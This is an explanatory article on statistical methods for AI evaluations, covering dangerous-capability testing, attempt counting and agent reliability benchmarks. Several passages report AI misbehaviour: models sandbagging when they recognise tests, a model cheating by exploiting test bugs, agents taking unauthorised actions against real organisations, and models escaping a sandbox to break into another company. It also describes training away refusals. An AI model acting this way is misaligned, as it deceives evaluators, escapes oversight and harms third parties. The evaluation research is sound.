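AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, getting no harmful answers on all 520 shifts the odds against the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If p is 0.1%, the factor is only about 1.3. A model that answers harmfully 0.1% of the time would pass the test without a harmful answer 59% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 for a model with a rate of 1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

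A skilled tester can get much more evidence from each trial than a fixed benchmark can. If a testing campaign would find harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single campaign that finds none raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would find harmful output in 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5.

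To measure how often a procedure detects a capability, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have that capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure detects the capability in them. But a positive control may not exist for a capability that no model has yet shown. The evidence is also weaker if a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, because the control then makes the procedure look more sensitive than it is.

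Kaur also warns that a tester who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 has a related problem. It reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, counting by prompt although the model answered each one five times. Users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't give enough information to work out the rate per answer.

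### Which version of the model to test

A released model may refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model can do. In Wallace and colleagues' study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Evaluators therefore often test a version without refusal training or with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). Testing both shows how much protection the safeguards add, provided no one can bypass or remove them.

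The choice of checkpoint also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

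Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, ten attempts each would still produce a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time, and a gap of 3 to 0 about a fifth of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides stronger evidence by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The early checkpoint was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later one was well ahead. Some commentators who thought Anthropic had exaggerated were relying on results from the early checkpoint.

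Further training can make a model consistently give the same wrong answer to a problem that its base model sometimes solved. Removing refusals doesn't undo that training, so even thousands of samples from the refusal-free version may miss the solution. Sampling the base model or an early checkpoint many times could reveal it. In Yang's mathematics tests, this affected at most a few percent of problems, and nobody knows whether the share is similar for dangerous tasks.

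Whether a lost solution adds to the risk depends on what an attacker can obtain. Customers who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot reach its base model. But anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and a little training can restore an ability that prompting no longer brings out, as Dierking and colleagues found with opposing views. So for a model with public weights, the most informative version to test is one fine-tuned for the dangerous task.

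### Fine-tuning an open-weight model for the worst case

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before the company published the model's weights. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two dangerous domains, biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialist questions and gave the model a web browser. The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a test system to find hidden text.

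The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Its score on the long-form threat questions rose from zero to above that of human experts, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model from the same year, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. Having several copies of the model vote on multiple-choice questions did not improve the results.

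The cybersecurity training changed little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

The researchers also tried SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts, and a form of best-of-k in which the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose one. Neither raised scores by more than four percentage points. Allowing repeated attempts until one succeeded had more potential. They extended a fitted curve to estimate that pass@k on the professional challenges would reach 75% at 367 attempts, though extrapolated pass@k figures like this one are rough.

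These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. One well-equipped team could not bring gpt-oss up to o3's level overall. This doesn't show that fine-tuning adds little in general, because the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have brought out more capability. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

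### How evaluators count attempts

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reviewed how seven AI companies tested for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested models without safety mitigations and gave attempt counts for some tests, but neither reported fine-tuning a model for a specific task. The review found no mention of repeated attempts in the reports of Google DeepMind and Meta. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no tests at all. The table lists the counts from the review, with AISI's method for comparison:

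| Evaluator | Test | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capture-the-flag | At least one success in 30 attempts |
| Anthropic | Long-form virology | At least one success in 5 attempts |
| OpenAI | Capture-the-flag | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| OpenAI | Multiple-choice biology | Most common of 32 answers |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement | Usually one attempt |
| AISI | Capture-the-flag, recent models | Average success over 5 attempts |

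A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at every capture-the-flag challenge would score 10% by AISI's method, 72% by OpenAI's and 96% by Anthropic's. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each challenge would let readers calculate whichever score suits the threat they have in mind.

Token limits complicate the comparison further, because a long attempt gives the model time to recover from mistakes that would end a short one. AISI's main series of cyber tests allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In "The Last Ones", models were still making progress when they reached a limit of 100 million tokens.

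For the newest models, the number of attempts matters less on some tests. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
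| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78%. Even at that rate, at least one of two attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Pass@1 and pass@k therefore support the same conclusion about this network. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models' cyber capability as "Critical", a rating OpenAI had not given to gpt-oss or o3.

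The success rate against a real company could be lower. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Repeating the test would not reduce the uncertainty from these differences.

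Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, reports how many challenges a model solves at least once. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, but its average success rate on them was 28%. It also solved all 22 shorter challenges at least once, but succeeded in only 56% of attempts at those that involved avoiding detection. On FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, it solved 19 of 197 challenges. Irregular tested the model without the safeguards used in deployment and doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge.

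Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra, the newer model, with Sol on an updated version of FrontierCyber. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. On the long scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 shorter challenges at least once. It succeeded in every attempt in two of the three categories, so the two challenges it never solved must be in the third, avoiding detection. Its average success rate in that category was 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%, although Sol had solved every challenge in that category at least once in the earlier test. Astra could therefore have a lower ceiling than Sol despite similar average success, but the difference involves only two challenges, and the number of attempts may have changed between the tests.

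### The case against testing only with many attempts

Testing at large k is expensive. Ruling out a success rate of 2% on a single task, at 95% confidence, takes 149 failures in a row. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 149 runs would cost about $64,000 and take more than 6,000 hours in total, though many could run at once.

Each additional run can also do harm. AISI reported in August 2026 that it ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. None of these actions succeeded, and almost all came from one model. At that average rate, 30 runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one such incident. In July, according to CSIS, models in one of OpenAI's internal cyber tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at another AI company,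 Hugging Face.

More attempts also make it more likely that a grading error will produce a false success. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do a task at all has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test to find the expected answer. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reading the runs that were graded as successes, which are few when real successes are rare.

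A test with many attempts may assume more tries than a real attacker would get, since few people can make hundreds of attempts on a live network unnoticed or carry out hundreds of laboratory procedures. Pass@100 can also hide large differences in reliability. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts scores 99.4%, and one that succeeds in half of them scores almost exactly 100%. On the closely watched network described earlier, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding before being detected with the first model and a 91% chance with the second.

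CSIS recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a particular person could already do with existing tools. If an older public model also reaches 99% in 100 attempts, a new model with the same score adds little for someone who can work offline and check every result, but it could still add a lot for someone who gets only one attempt.

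## What repeated runs show about deployed agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to change a hotel booking usually runs it once and doesn't watch it work. Pass@1 is the chance that this run succeeds. A company that handles the same request hundreds of times also needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because it has to get the request right every time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters less to both. It is useful only if somebody can pick out the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm, but a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong booking.

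Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench (2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, apply the same idea on a larger scale. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. A run passes only if the final records contain every required change and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times. These are five of the 18 models:

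| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

Opus 5 has the highest pass^20, and Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20. Most of the pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks in every run, which is 13.4% of the total, but its reported pass^20 is 17.6%. Opus 5's figure exactly matches the 241 tasks it passed in every run, so the paper seems to have used a different formula for that model.

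GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra's results varied between runs on only 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. A company that repeats one of Astra's 231 reliable tasks can be fairly confident of the result. A company that can check every result and undo failures would do better with Kimi-K3, which eventually passed 116 more tasks. The two models are about equal for a user who runs five different, randomly drawn tasks once each, because the chance that all five succeed depends only on pass@1 and is 6% to 7% for both.

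Some of the variation between runs comes from outside the agent. Another model plays the user and words its replies differently each time. Technical errors also count as failures. If 1% of runs failed for technical reasons, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 82%.

### Reliability in API and coding tasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks, running each model five times on every task. The tasks required agents to call web services, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a sensor reading. The share of tasks a model passed at least once in five runs ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%. The share it passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points. The researchers estimate that chance alone would produce a spread of about seven points in the second measure.

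The models look so similar on the first measure partly because the tasks are easy. Most models passed around 90% of the single-step tasks on one attempt, which left little room for differences in pass@5. On the harder tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, pass@20 ranges from 71% to 94% even among the five models above. So reliability is not always the main difference between models.

The same study tested the common practice of predicting how often long jobs succeed by multiplying the success rates of their separate steps. For chains of 20 steps, this method predicted that 41% of runs would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final step and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because an agent that handles the early steps of a job tends to handle the later ones too.

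In coding, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, gave agents 284 tasks that involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or restructuring code. Each agent had three attempts:

| Model and agent program | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Opus 4.6, mini-SWE-agent | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% |

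The last two agents solved about the same share of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), but the share solved on all three attempts (pass^3) was about seven percentage points higher for Opus 4.6. The software around the model also matters. Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 by more than five points compared with a minimal program, but hardly changed its pass^3.

A language model graded much of this work against a checklist, and its grades for the same answer can vary. When the researchers had it grade 30 answers five times each, all five grades agreed on 99.2% of checklist items. A codebase question has about ten items, and an answer must satisfy all of them. If the unstable items were spread evenly, about 8% of answers would contain at least one, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the grader.

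### Consistent outcomes, paths and costs

Two runs can both succeed while taking different steps and costing different amounts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these kinds of consistency separately. Their score for outcomes is:

outcome consistency = E[(2p − 1)^2]

Here p is again the chance of success on a task, and E averages over tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Expanding the square gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the score is a rescaling of the variance between attempts.

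One measure of path consistency compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the sequence of actions. Suppose an agent checks the policy, looks up the order and issues a refund. In the next run, it looks up the order first, then checks the policy and issues the refund. The first measure is a perfect 1 because the actions are the same, but the second is 1/3. The score for resource use falls as time, money or the number of calls varies more between runs.

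Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from 2024 to 2026 five times each on GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and on a corrected part of τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. An overall reliability score rose only slightly over those two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score also covers resistance to faults, resistance to rewording, and how well the agent's confidence predicts success.

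These results are hard to interpret because a model can get better without becoming more consistent. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 before it returns to 0.64. In the study, small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Small models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors.

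An agent seems more likely to be correct when it chooses the same tools on every run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) scored 1,140 runs of tool-calling agents. When an agent chose nearly the same tools each time, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when its choices varied more. Variation in the details passed to those tools, such as the wording of a search, did not predict success.

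### Does training make agents steadier?

These benchmarks mainly compare finished models, so they can't show that reinforcement learning made any model more consistent. Few researchers report pass^k for the same model before and after training.

Li and colleagues come close. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on separate business tasks and then tested them on Thinkingbox-Bench, but they report only pass@1 for the trained models. Their standard errors contain more information, because they depend on how much success rates vary from task to task. Since pass^2 equals the square of pass@1 plus this variance, the published figures imply roughly the following, after a correction for having only 20 runs per task:

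| Model | pass@1, before and after | pass^2, before and after | Chance that two runs disagree, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52% → 61% | 38% → 51% | 27% → 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% → 53% | 21% → 43% | 24% → 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% → 13% | 2% → 8% | 7% → 11% |

Two runs "disagree" if one passes and the other fails. After training, all three models were more likely to pass both runs, and the two larger models' runs disagreed less often. The smallest model's runs disagreed more often because it had started out failing almost everything, and two failures count as agreement. Pass@2, the chance that at least one of two runs passes, also rose, from about 65% to 71% for Qwen3.8-27B, so greater reliability did not reduce the share of tasks solved within two attempts. The table covers one training run per model.

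Other before-and-after comparisons also found gains in consistency. Milletarì and Kundu found that fine-tuning an agent improved pass^k more clearly than pass@k, at both 5 and 20 attempts. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning mainly increased the number of mathematics problems on which all or nearly all of 16 answers were correct. DPO raised pass^4 in Ganguly and colleagues' solver-assisted models.

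*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) does not report pass^k, but it does test whether training narrows the range of tasks an agent can solve. On 270 software issues kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 31.9% to 43.0% after SFT and reinforcement learning, and pass@8 rose from 46.7% to 60.7%. In mathematics, base models sometimes overtook their trained versions when given hundreds of attempts per task, but none of these studies used that many. Few users would run an agent that often on one task, so this gap matters less for deployment than for measuring a ceiling.

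### When every run makes the same mistake

An agent that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out. Running it again or taking a majority vote won't correct the error, and agreement between the runs can make the answer look safer than it is.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, separates the two kinds of agreement:

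agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict every time

If an agent's five runs agree on 80% of cases but are all correct on only 60% (pass^5), the agent makes the same mistake in all five runs on 20% of cases. A deployer who knows only the agreement rate can't tell these cases from the correct ones.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence on ordinary tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 agent runs and found that consistent behaviour went with correct answers overall. The relationship reversed on hard questions (defined as those the models usually got wrong), where a user would most want reassurance. Of 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question, the scorer marked 52 wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the reference, which leaves roughly 36 of the 61 wrong.

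Some repeated mistakes depend on the form of the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every replication on 28% of the cases from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. But when the researchers shuffled the options, the model's most common answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so part of the agreement came from a preference for a particular letter. Changing the order of the options or the wording between runs is therefore a better test than repeating an identical prompt.

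Asking a different model may not help either. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents data from industrial processes to analyse. In 18 of the tasks, an early check showed that the process was unstable, which ruled out the standard calculation of how well it meets its specifications. The agents did the calculation anyway in 216 of their 234 first attempts at these tasks, and followed the correct alternative route in only six. Eleven of the 13 agents never got any of these tasks right three times in a row.

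The automatic scoring was strict, because it counted the calculation as an error even if the agent's report left out the result. Experts who read a sample of reports from across the benchmark estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or changed course. That is far below the error rate from the automatic scoring but still high.

When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the job, its accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. Most of the other agents improved much less.

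Consistent mistakes also occur in ordinary programming. In one SWE Atlas task, the agent had to make a function return a saved result when called a second time. Sonnet 4.6's code reran the whole calculation instead and failed the hidden test for this requirement on all three attempts.

### When retries help

A deployment can benefit from varied attempts if it can easily check results and discard the failures. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of the code and keep only a version that passes the tests.

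The check has to be accurate, especially on tasks that the agent rarely solves. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent tries again until the check accepts something. The accepted result is right 94% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 34% of the time if each attempt has a 5% chance. If the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, any result the check accepts is wrong.

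An agent's own behaviour is not a reliable sign that it completed the task. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs on Thinkingbox-Bench. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, received no error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally. A user would have had to inspect the database to discover these failures.

Retries are also risky when actions are hard to undo. In 43% of those failed runs, the agent left behind an unwanted change, such as a duplicate record. Even with a perfect check, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and repeats each job until it succeeds would fail about 67 times for every 100 jobs completed, and about 29 of those failures would leave an unwanted change. For payments, deletions and messages to customers, the first attempt is often the only one that counts. Wan and colleagues therefore consider pass^5 the more relevant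 measure for agents that act on live systems.

Some deployments can use an agent's varied outputs without acting on all of them. The agent drafts several plans or works on a test copy, and a person or program picks the one that takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant when its work is reviewed but unacceptable if it works alone.

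When nobody can review an agent's work, the deployer needs to reduce variation between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions made agents more reliable. The remaining variation may have come from agents choosing different plans, so the paper also tested whether information from earlier runs could help agents choose better plans in later runs.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting minimum acceptable results before testing, and running more tests where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It takes 299 runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that an agent succeeds on a task at least 99% of the time.
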